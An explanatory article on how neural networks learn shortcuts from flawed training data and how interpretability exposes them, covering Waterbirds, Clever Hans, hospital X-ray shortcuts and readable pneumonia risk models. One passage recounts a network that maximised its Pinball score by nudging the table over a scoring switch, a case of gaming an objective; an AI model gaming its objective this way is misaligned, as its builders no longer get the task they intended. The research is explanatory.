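# Biased training data and debugging neural networks: how insight into a model exposes what it has learned from flawed data

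## What biased training data is, and what it means to debug a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of a species or the next word. It learns how to do this from examples rather than from rules written by programmers, so it also learns any unwanted patterns in those examples. Training data is biased, in the broad sense common in machine learning, when it differs systematically from what the builders want the network to learn. Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, develops methods for finding out what a trained network relies on. A standard argument for this research is that it exposes faults the network learned from its data.

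### How a network learns from examples

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds as its running example. Each training example pairs a photograph $x$ with a target $y$, the answer the network should give. In a sorting task like this one, the target is a label, "waterbird" or "landbird".

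The network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $\rho$:

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The values $a$, called activations, change with each photograph. The weights $w$ and constants $b$ stay the same, and they hold everything the network has learned.

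Before training, the weights are random and so are the answers. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an output lies from its target: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Training looks for the weights, written together as $\theta$, that make the average loss over all $N$ examples as small as possible. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, gives the standard formula:

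$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The search uses the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight alone increased slightly. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient on further examples and repeats. Developers first train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, this way to predict the next piece of text in very large collections. They then fine-tune the models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

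The formula has no term for beaks or feathers. As Steinmann and colleagues point out, the network receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the target. Using the water behind the bird as a cue can lower the loss just as using its webbed feet can, and the water is often easier to learn.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Builders therefore report accuracy on a held-out test set, usually made by splitting one collection at random into a training part and a test part. This test can reveal memorising, but not a flaw that runs through the whole collection.

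### Five kinds of flaw

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the target that holds in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Steinmann and colleagues first identify the features relevant to solving the task as intended. They then count a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature outside that set. Some of these correlations also exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more of their time near water. Others come from sampling, as when every waterbird picture in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) studies the same problem in sound recordings, examining classifiers that detect one sound by the presence of another that accompanies it in the dataset.

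*UNMASK* treats an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ as a suspicious pair if $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. A computer can check this by counting. But webbed feet also meet the condition, so counting only finds candidates, and someone who knows the task has to decide which of them are spurious. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. A model has learned a shortcut when its decision rule relies on a spurious correlation.

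An under-represented group is a set of inputs that the model will encounter in use but that makes up too small a share of the training data to shape what it learns. Suppose landbirds photographed over water account for 20 of 1,000 training pictures. A network that relies on the background alone could get all 20 wrong and still be right 98% of the time. Because training minimises average loss, those 20 pictures carry only 2% of the weight. They also don't reliably stop the network from relying on the background. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that a network can easily overfit the few examples of such a group. It then learns them as exceptions and still relies on the background for everything else.

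Labels can be wrong, meaning that the recorded target differs from the correct answer for that example. Random errors partly cancel out, but the network learns systematic ones as part of the rule. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter in the third edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes the crudest case, in which a programmer accidentally switches the two target classes. A label is prejudiced when the error depends on who the person is. If managers have rated women's job applications below equally good ones from men, and a firm uses those ratings as targets, the network minimizes its loss by reproducing the ratings, including their prejudice.

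The records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, which makes the target a poor stand-in for what the builders want. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that had learned to play the Atari game Pinball, with the score as its measure of success. The network moved the ball into a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball ran back and forth over the switch indefinitely. It never used the flippers. A physical pinball machine would have registered a tilt after a few such shoves, but the video game counted every point correctly, and the network's score was beyond human performance.

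The remaining flaw arises in preference training, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair is marked as better, and the model shifts towards the preferred kind. An unintended pattern in preference data is any property that the preferred answers have more often than the rejected ones, although nobody meant to reward it. For example, if annotators always pick the more accurate answer, and the accurate answers also tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by writing longer answers. Such a pattern is a spurious correlation in which the target is the annotators' mark. It is harder to spot than a signature in the corner of a photograph because it lies in the difference between two texts, each of which may look fine by itself.

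Most flaws in training data are accidental, but attackers sometimes plant them on purpose, which is called data poisoning. Researchers also plant flaws, because a method for detecting them is easiest to evaluate on flaws the researchers already know.

### Statistical bias and social bias

The word "bias" has a statistical meaning and a social one. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes statistical bias as an effect that systematically distorts a result so that it no longer represents what it should. Random error, by contrast, balances out on average. Social bias concerns the treatment of people, and the NIST report divides it into systemic and human bias. Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias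 in AI, NIST report argues* quotes the report as saying that systemic bias results from institutions operating in ways that disadvantage certain social groups, and that human bias can involve using someone's neighbourhood to fill in information missing from their file.

Either kind of bias can occur without the other. The photographer's signature distorts the bird data but harms no social group. A lender's files may describe the past exactly, including a lower repayment rate in a minority that employers and banks had excluded. A model that fits those files well makes no statistical error but may still disadvantage the minority. Steinmann and colleagues discuss this as historical bias, a correlation in the true distribution that people may not want a model to reflect, and observe that it differs little technically from the link between waterbirds and water. Both kinds of bias are present when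 the data misrepresents the world and the error affects one group of people, as with prejudiced hiring labels or a medical dataset with few patients of one ethnicity.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Better sampling can correct a distorted sample, but a larger and more careful record of an unjust past will still reflect that injustice. Schwartz and colleagues add that bias can emerge while people are using a system, and examining the training data would not reveal this kind.

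### Debugging without a faulty line

Suppose an ordinary program should accept applicants aged 18 and over but rejects everyone who is exactly 18. The fault is in one place in the code, where anyone who knows the programming language can read it. A programmer traces the computation to the comparison, finds "greater than" where "greater than or equal to" belongs, changes it, and runs the program again.

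A network has no such line. Its code is largely the equation for a single unit, repeated an enormous number of times, and may be entirely correct. The weights are a long list of numbers, none of which stands for "water in the background". The network relies on the background because of many weights acting together, some of which may also help it recognise birds. This reliance originates in the choice of photographs. Networks can also have ordinary programming errors, such as the switched classes, but here debugging means identifying a learned rule, tracing it to its source in the data, and changing the data or the model until the rule is gone. To identify the rule, researchers use explanations, which are outputs meant to show what a model relies on, such as a map of the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the answer.

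Lapuschkin and colleagues applied such maps to two models that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models had excellent test scores. One was a neural network, and its maps highlighted the horse and rider. The maps for the other, an older type of image model called a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner of certain horse pictures, where there was a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Cutting the tag out greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Only one of the two models learned this shortcut from the same photographs, so inspecting the data alone could not have shown whether a given model had the fault.

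### The horse that could not count

The team named this behaviour after another horse, Clever Hans, who was the subject of a debate in Berlin in 1904. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had trained him in arithmetic, reading and the calendar, and Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. Thousands of spectators, including leading trick-trainers, could find no signal, and in September a commission of thirteen men reported no sign of trickery. Hans even answered strangers while his owner was away.

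In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) describes varying whether the questioner knew the answer, which no one had done at the exhibitions. Hans read numbers from cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could certainly see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number.

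"Clever Hans strategy" has since become another name for a shortcut. Hans was asked new questions at each exhibition, but nearly always by someone who knew the answers, much as a held-out test set contains new photographs with the same signature in the corner. The case is also awkward for anyone who recommends looking inside models, because Pfungst exposed the shortcut by controlling what Hans could see and counting the correct answers, without examining what happened inside the horse.

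### The argument in four premises

*Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, puts the case for insight at its strongest. Models pick up biases from their training data by default, the chapter argues, and people can debug and audit a model only if they can interpret it. Its example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

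1. Networks learn the flaws in their training data.
2. The usual test score does not show it.
3. Looking into the model does show it, even where nobody suspected the fault.
4. Knowing the fault allows its repair.

The first claim can only be that flaws in a dataset end up in models often enough to matter, since the PASCAL VOC photographs show that not every flaw ends up in every model. The basic reason for the second claim, according to Delzer and Bender, is that test examples often contain the same spurious correlations as the training examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also shows mathematically that relying on a spurious correlation can improve a regression model's performance on data from the same source.

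The argument depends most on the third premise, which combines two claims: an explanation has to reflect what the model uses, and a person who looks at it has to recognise a problem they had not thought of. Someone who already suspects that the model relies on snow, and then sees a map with the snow marked, has only confirmed a suspicion, which does not satisfy the second claim. The fourth premise can fail even when the other three hold, because a repair may need information that the diagnosis does not supply. Delzer and Bender report that many correction methods require someone to mark which training examples belong to which group, which is often infeasible in practice.

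The word "only" in the older chapter goes beyond all four premises because it rules out any other way of finding the fault. *Goals of Interpretability* drops the word and makes the weaker claim that interpretability helps with debugging. Pfungst's experiments favour the weaker claim. Which claim is right for networks matters a great deal, because many people with a reason to check a model have black-box access, which means they can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights.

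## How a network fits the flaws in its data, and why its test score hides them

The first two premises, that networks learn the flaws in their data and that the usual test score does not show it, both follow from what training minimises. Statisticians call the average loss over the training examples the empirical risk, and the procedure empirical risk minimisation. Dividing the examples into groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, shows what this average rewards:

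$$\hat R(\theta) = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\hat R_g(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat R_g$ is the average loss within the group. A small group therefore gets little weight, even if most of the pictures the network is later used on will come from that group.

### A background rule and a shape rule

A dataset might contain 1,000 bird photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with 95% of each kind shown on their usual background of water or land. A rule based only on the background, which labels a picture "waterbird" whenever the picture contains water, would be right on 950 pictures. A rule based only on body shape would be right on 90% of the pictures, whatever the background, because birds are often small or half hidden.

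Training favours the background rule because it gives a lower loss. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. If the confidence of each rule's predictions equals the rule's accuracy, the average loss is 0.199 for the background rule and 0.325 for the shape rule.

A network can also combine the two cues. Suppose the two rules make their mistakes independently. Both are then right on 855 pictures, the background alone on 95, the shape alone on 45, and neither on 5. The rules disagree on 140 pictures, and the background is right on 95 of those, so the best combination always follows the background. Using the shape as well lowers the loss to 0.119, because the network can be less confident when the cues conflict, but it changes none of the answers. The network still misclassifies every waterbird on land, even though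 it has learned something about the shape of waterbirds.

The accuracy of each rule on new pictures depends on how many of them show the usual background:

| Test pictures with the usual background | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| none | 0% | 90% |

A random split of the collection produces a test set like the one in the first row. The 95% is a correct estimate of how the background rule will do on more pictures from the same source, but it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for other places. A builder who chooses between the two models by test score will pick the background rule, which does worse than the other model wherever fewer than 90% of birds appear on their usual background.

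### Simple cues win even when they predict less

The network in this example relies on the background because the background predicts the label better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can rely on a simple cue even when that cue predicts the label less well than a more complex one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. The team measured a cue's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A cue that needs only a single threshold is simpler than one whose values alternate between the two classes in seven bands.

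In one experiment, each example was a list of numbers. The first number predicted the label through a single threshold, but with only 95% accuracy, because some examples fell into a noisy zone around the threshold. Each of the other numbers predicted the label perfectly through seven alternating bands. Small networks trained on this data reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. When the team shuffled the first number among the examples, which broke its link to the label, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. The networks had relied on the first number alone, even though they could learn the perfect predictors and reached 100% when trained without it. A search over four training settings, including the learning rate, did not change this reliance on the first number.

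For a still simpler dataset, Shah and colleagues proved that this happens. The data has $d$ numbers per example, of which one predicts the label through a threshold, one predicts it through three bands, and the rest are noise. Both informative numbers are perfect predictors. After training, a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units has weights of about

$$|w_{\text{threshold}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{\text{bands}}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

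The weight on the simple cue is larger by a factor that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, and the weights on the banded cue stay close to their random starting values.

These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in natural data. Shah and colleagues moved closer to photographs by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a vehicle picture, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, and randomising the vehicles had no effect on their answers. Yet one of the four reached 95.4% when it had to work from the vehicles.

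Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a preference for simple cues and a reliance on spurious ones is a hypothesis. The flaw in a dataset need not be simpler than the proper evidence, but it often is. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) report that a cue is easy to learn when it occurs in many examples, covers a large and central area, and varies little. Water, for example, fills most of a picture. A source tag is tiny but looks nearly the same each time, whereas a horse can face any direction.

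### Starved gradients and memorised exceptions

One cue can crowd out another partly because of the gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how, once a network handles an example correctly using one cue, that example contributes little to the gradient, which leaves too little signal for learning the other cues.

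The bird photographs can show the size of the effect. Suppose a model adds up two votes, one from the background and one from the shape, each with its own weight. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer for picture $i$, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the shape points to the right answer and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one. With the logarithmic loss, the force that raises the weight on shape is

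$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,s_i$$

At the start, every $p_i$ is 0.5. The shape is right on 900 pictures and wrong on 100, so the force is $0.5 \times (900-100) = 400$. If the model first learns to follow the background with 95% confidence, the 950 usual pictures contribute $0.05 \times (855-95) = 38$ and the 50 unusual ones contribute $0.95 \times (45-5) = 38$. The total force drops from 400 to 76, and half of the 76 comes from the 50 unusual pictures.

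A large network can also memorise those 50 pictures. It then gets them right from details unrelated to shape, such as the exact arrangement of some leaves, and their contribution of 38 disappears. They were also the only pictures keeping the model's confidence in the background from rising above 95%. If that confidence rises to 99%, the usual pictures contribute only $0.01 \times 760 = 7.6$, which is 2% of the original force.

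In this calculation the force becomes small but does not reach zero, so starvation slows the learning of the second cue without necessarily stopping it. Longer training may still not help in practice. *Gradient Starvation* trains a network with 500 hidden units on two arrangements of points in a plane that differ by a slight shift. The network uses both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points when no straight line can separate the classes, but ignores the vertical position when one can. In the latter case, longer training, several standard ways of preventing overfitting and a different optimiser all failed to make the network use the vertical position.

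### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The bird example has a real counterpart in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching background, and 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each kind appeared on water and half on land, so there were enough unusual pictures to measure performance on them.

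The team then reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, and did the same for two existing datasets. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and the task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions.

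| Dataset | Cue | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four groups by their shares of the skewed training set when they calculated the average, so the 97.3% is roughly what a random split would have given. The 60.0% comes from the same model and test pictures, but it appears only when accuracy is calculated separately for each group.

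On the training pictures the Waterbirds model was right 100% of the time in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted these exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Under ordinary training, preventing memorisation made the network rely even less on the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. A model that cannot fit every picture gets its lowest average loss by misclassifying the smallest group. The team obtained much better results by combining these restrictions with a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group, but that method needs a group label for every training picture.

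Later experiments reproduce the gap. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained five image networks on Waterbirds and found worst-group accuracies between 46% and 70%. Mulchandani and Kim report a worst-group accuracy of 74.8% and an average of 98.1% for ordinary training. The choice of network and training settings thus matters a good deal, but every model's accuracy on the worst group was well below its average.

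Separating the effect of the flaw from the difficulty of the task requires training the same network on the same birds without the skew. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) did this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They paired the birds with random backgrounds for a clean training set, then replaced 127 of every 128 pictures with versions on the matching background. On clean test pictures, the error rate rose from 2.1% to 18.2% for ResNet-18, a common image network, and from 0.8% to 10.9% for ConvNeXt-T, a more modern one. With 15 of every 16 pictures replaced, the error rates were 8.5% and 3.7%, respectively. This is the most direct support for the first premise, since only the training backgrounds differed.

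Le and colleagues varied the skew more widely. They kept the number of training pictures fixed and changed the share of each class that appeared on the unusual background. ResNet-18 then had the following accuracies on the two unusual groups:

| Unusual backgrounds in training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

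In the last row, a network that used only the background would score zero on both groups, and nothing in that training set penalised such a rule. ResNet-18 still recognised some of the birds, so simplicity bias was weaker here than in the artificial data of Shah and colleagues. One likely reason is that Le and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the network did not have to learn animal shapes from scratch.

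Balanced backgrounds, in the first row, removed the difference between birds on land and on water, but waterbirds remained harder to classify than landbirds, possibly because there were fewer of them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm a group even when the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

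### Hospitals and coloured patches

Delzer and Bender recount the best-known medical case, in which a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers specific to each hospital rather than on the state of the lungs. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that pneumonia was more common at some of the hospitals in the study than at others, so identifying the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis.

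Suppose a dataset has 1,000 scans from an intensive-care hospital, 80% of which show pneumonia, and 1,000 from a clinic, 5% of which do. A network that labels every hospital scan "pneumonia" and every clinic scan "healthy" is right on 800 and 950 of them, or 87.5% overall, even though it cannot tell a sick patient from a healthy one within either institution. If the builders pool the scans and split them at random into training and test sets, the network will score about 87.5% on the test set too. Testing it on scans from a third institution would expose the fault. So would scoring the clinic's sick patients separately, because the network misses all of them.

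Pahde and colleagues mention a similar failure in systems for detecting COVID-19, which learned confounding shortcuts from the scans rather than signs of the disease. The danger is greater than with birds because medical data often comes from few sites, each with its own equipment and mix of patients.

Researchers have measured the effect in skin cancer images. The ISIC collection contains photographs of harmless and malignant skin lesions, some with a coloured patch next to the lesion. In the training data that Le and colleagues used, 5,526 of the 11,840 harmless lesions had a patch, and none of the 1,571 malignant ones did. A test set drawn at random from this data would contain no malignant lesions with patches, so no way of averaging or grouping the test results could show how the model classifies one.

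Le and colleagues therefore added patches to test pictures of malignant lesions. ResNet-18 recognised 57% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one. It missed 43% even without a patch, so the patch explains only part of the failure. The two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, did worst of the five networks on malignant lesions with a patch, recognising 16% and 12%. All five networks had average accuracies between 83% and 86%.

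### Weak cues

The flaw in Waterbirds affects nearly all of the data, which makes it comparatively easy to notice. Mulchandani and Kim studied cues that occur in only a small part of the data. In one experiment they drew a line through the middle of 100 training pictures from one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Those pictures made up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. They then drew the same line through test pictures of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

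The result depended on which 100 pictures contained the line. The team had ranked the pictures by difficulty, using the distance $\lVert p(w,x)-y\rVert_2$ between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training. The network misclassified almost none of the test pictures when the line was in the 100 easiest pictures, but nearly all of them when it was in the 100 hardest.

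Gradient starvation may explain the difference. In an easy picture, the object itself soon produces a confident right answer, so the line adds nothing. In a hard picture, the loss stays high, so any cue that lowers it receives a strong gradient. The course of training fits this account. With easy pictures, the network relied on the line during the first epochs (passes through the data) and later stopped using it, while with hard pictures its reliance stayed the same or grew.

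Natural photographs gave a similar result. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women in a version of CelebA where 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Accuracy on women with glasses dropped sharply. Removing a small number of the pictures of men with glasses before training, the ones hardest to learn, largely prevented the drop. Removing as many as 97% of the pictures of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, had no effect.

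Someone who audits a dataset by counting would rank a cue in 0.2% of the pictures far below one in 95% of them, and could be badly wrong about which matters. Some automatic methods also fail here, because they detect pictures with a strong shortcut by how much sooner the network learns them than the rest. Mulchandani and Kim found that pictures with a weak cue are spread evenly from easy to hard, and that such methods could not pick them out even when half of the men wore glasses. Their own remedy is to discard the hardest pictures in each class, which works without identifying the cue, so the builders don't learn what was wrong with the data.

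The timing of the removal seems to matter. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had already learned a rare cue and trained them for another 70 epochs on the data without the examples that contained it. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

### Where a shortcut sits in a network

If a shortcut occupied one layer or a few units, an inspector would know where to look. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this by dividing each network into six blocks of layers and training some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data, side by side. The simplest version has two parts, a feature extractor $f$ that turns the picture into internal activations and a classifier $c$ that turns those into an answer. A superscript $s$ or $c$ shows whether a part learned from skewed or clean data, and $\text{er}$ is the error rate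 on clean test pictures:

$$\text{encoding} = \text{er}(c^s, f^s) - \text{er}(c^s, f^c)$$

$$\text{forgetting} = \text{er}(c^c, f^s) - \text{er}(c^c, f^c)$$

In each term, the classifier is trained to work with the extractor it is paired with. Encoding measures how much an extractor trained on skewed data adds to the error when the classifier is also trained on skewed data. It shows how easily the classifier can pick up the background as a cue from the extractor's output. Forgetting measures how much error remains when the classifier is trained on clean data but paired with the skewed extractor, which may no longer carry enough information about the bird.

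No single block accounted for all of the encoding or all of the forgetting. In one vision transformer, trained on images with a digit in the corner that matched the class, the separate contributions of the six blocks added up to about 150% for encoding and about 3% for forgetting. Sums so far from 100% mean that the blocks act together, so testing them one at a time is misleading.

When Tsoy and Konstantinov instead added the blocks cumulatively from the input onwards, they found that earlier blocks mostly encoded the spurious cue and later ones mostly lost the proper one. In the transformer with the digits, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding, and the last block for about 80% of the forgetting. The encoding came later with hair colour and gender in CelebA, where around 60% of it took place in the fifth of six blocks in all four networks. Gender is a more abstract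 property than a digit in a corner, and it probably takes more layers to compute.

Le and colleagues looked at single units, or neurons, in the layer just before the answer. For each neuron they computed a map of the parts of a picture it responded to, kept only the strongest parts, and measured what share of them fell on the spurious region. With $b_{ij}$ as the map of neuron $i$ for picture $j$ and $m_j$ as the outline of the patch or background, both made of zeros and ones, the score over $N$ pictures is

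$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two grids are multiplied point by point, so the numerator measures their overlap. Someone has to draw the outline first, so the score can only be used to locate cues that are already known.

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of the picture. Its scores on the skin data ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded mainly to the patch, some mainly to the lesion, and those in between switched from picture to picture. Vision transformers compare all parts of a picture with one another from the start. The one that Le and colleagues examined had lower and more similar scores, averaging 0.23 against 0.40 for ResNet-18, and the team could not find a clear set of patch neurons in it. In one layer, several attention heads, the units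 that compare parts of the picture, linked the lesion directly to the patch. The transformer recognised only 16% of the malignant lesions that had a patch, so its lower scores do not mean that it relied less on the patch.

Even in ResNet-18, switching off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch only from 37% to 40%. Le and colleagues then searched the whole network for the connections that handled harmless lesions with patches, and removed them. After that, the network recognised about half of the malignant lesions, with or without a patch. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch had fallen from 57% to about 49%, because some of the removed connections had carried information about the disease as well as the patch.

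## Models that can be read directly, and what counts as a fault

Shortcuts are hard to find inside a neural network, but some other models are simple enough for a person to read. These models are the clearest test of whether insight into a model exposes flawed data, because the reader sees the model itself rather than an explanation of it that may be wrong.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the results as AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing would score 0.5. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard method that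 adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. On another dataset, the networks led by only about 0.02.

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. Under one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from people who badly needed it.

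The researchers inferred that networks trained on such data must have learned the same asthma rule, though nobody had seen it in them. This was plausible but not certain, since two models can learn different shortcuts from the same data, as the horse pictures with the source tag showed. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as deleting the asthma entry or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could correct it by changing a single weight.

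### A risk score made of curves

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second dataset, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features, such as age, heart rate and history of asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The team used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

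Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of the curve for feature $j$ at the patient's value. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues built the curves from small decision trees, so a curve can follow bends and jumps in the data.

The age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is 10% and the other curves contribute nothing, the predicted risk is 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for one aged 86. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so an editor can delete one without raising or lowering the predictions overall.

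To improve accuracy, the team added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. A reader can view each term as a coloured grid. The model's AUC was 0.857 with these terms and 0.854 without them. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees into a model nobody can read, scored 0.849. The readable model was about as accurate as the old networks had been on this dataset. The team did not report a result for the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.09.

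The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The project's researchers had not recognised either of these two patterns in the 1990s. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, explains that the rule-learning program had produced no rule about chest pain. This is good evidence for the third premise, that looking into a model reveals faults nobody suspected.

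The curves also revealed a gap in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no values in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered all patients in that range normal, and the records listed their heart rates as zero.

This kind of reading is harder with a large model. The model for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Its AUC of 0.783 matched that of boosted trees. Caruana and colleagues looked at the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than trying to go through all the curves. A reader who works this way could easily miss a harmful pattern in a term that ranks low for most patients.

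### Editing a curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing such curves on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can draw a straight line through it, level it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or remove the effect. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those affected by the edit, and for any chosen subgroup.

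The team used it on the pneumonia model. One researcher made the changes during a video call with a physician and two colleagues. The age curve dropped steeply after 100, which gave the oldest patients the predicted risk of people about 30 years younger. The drop could have been noise, since the data contained few patients of that age, or people who live that long might really recover better. The physician was more worried about denying them care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Among the 28 patients affected, the model now wrongly predicted that two survivors would die.

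The team also removed the asthma effect, so the model gave asthmatic patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit, because the right value may well be above average. The records can't show the right value, since most of these patients received intensive care. The test score can't show whether the edit improved the model, either. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model that stops relying on asthma will tend to score slightly worse even if it is safer to use.

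### The case for using only readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models should replace opaque ones wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and add explanations after training. Rudin first argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

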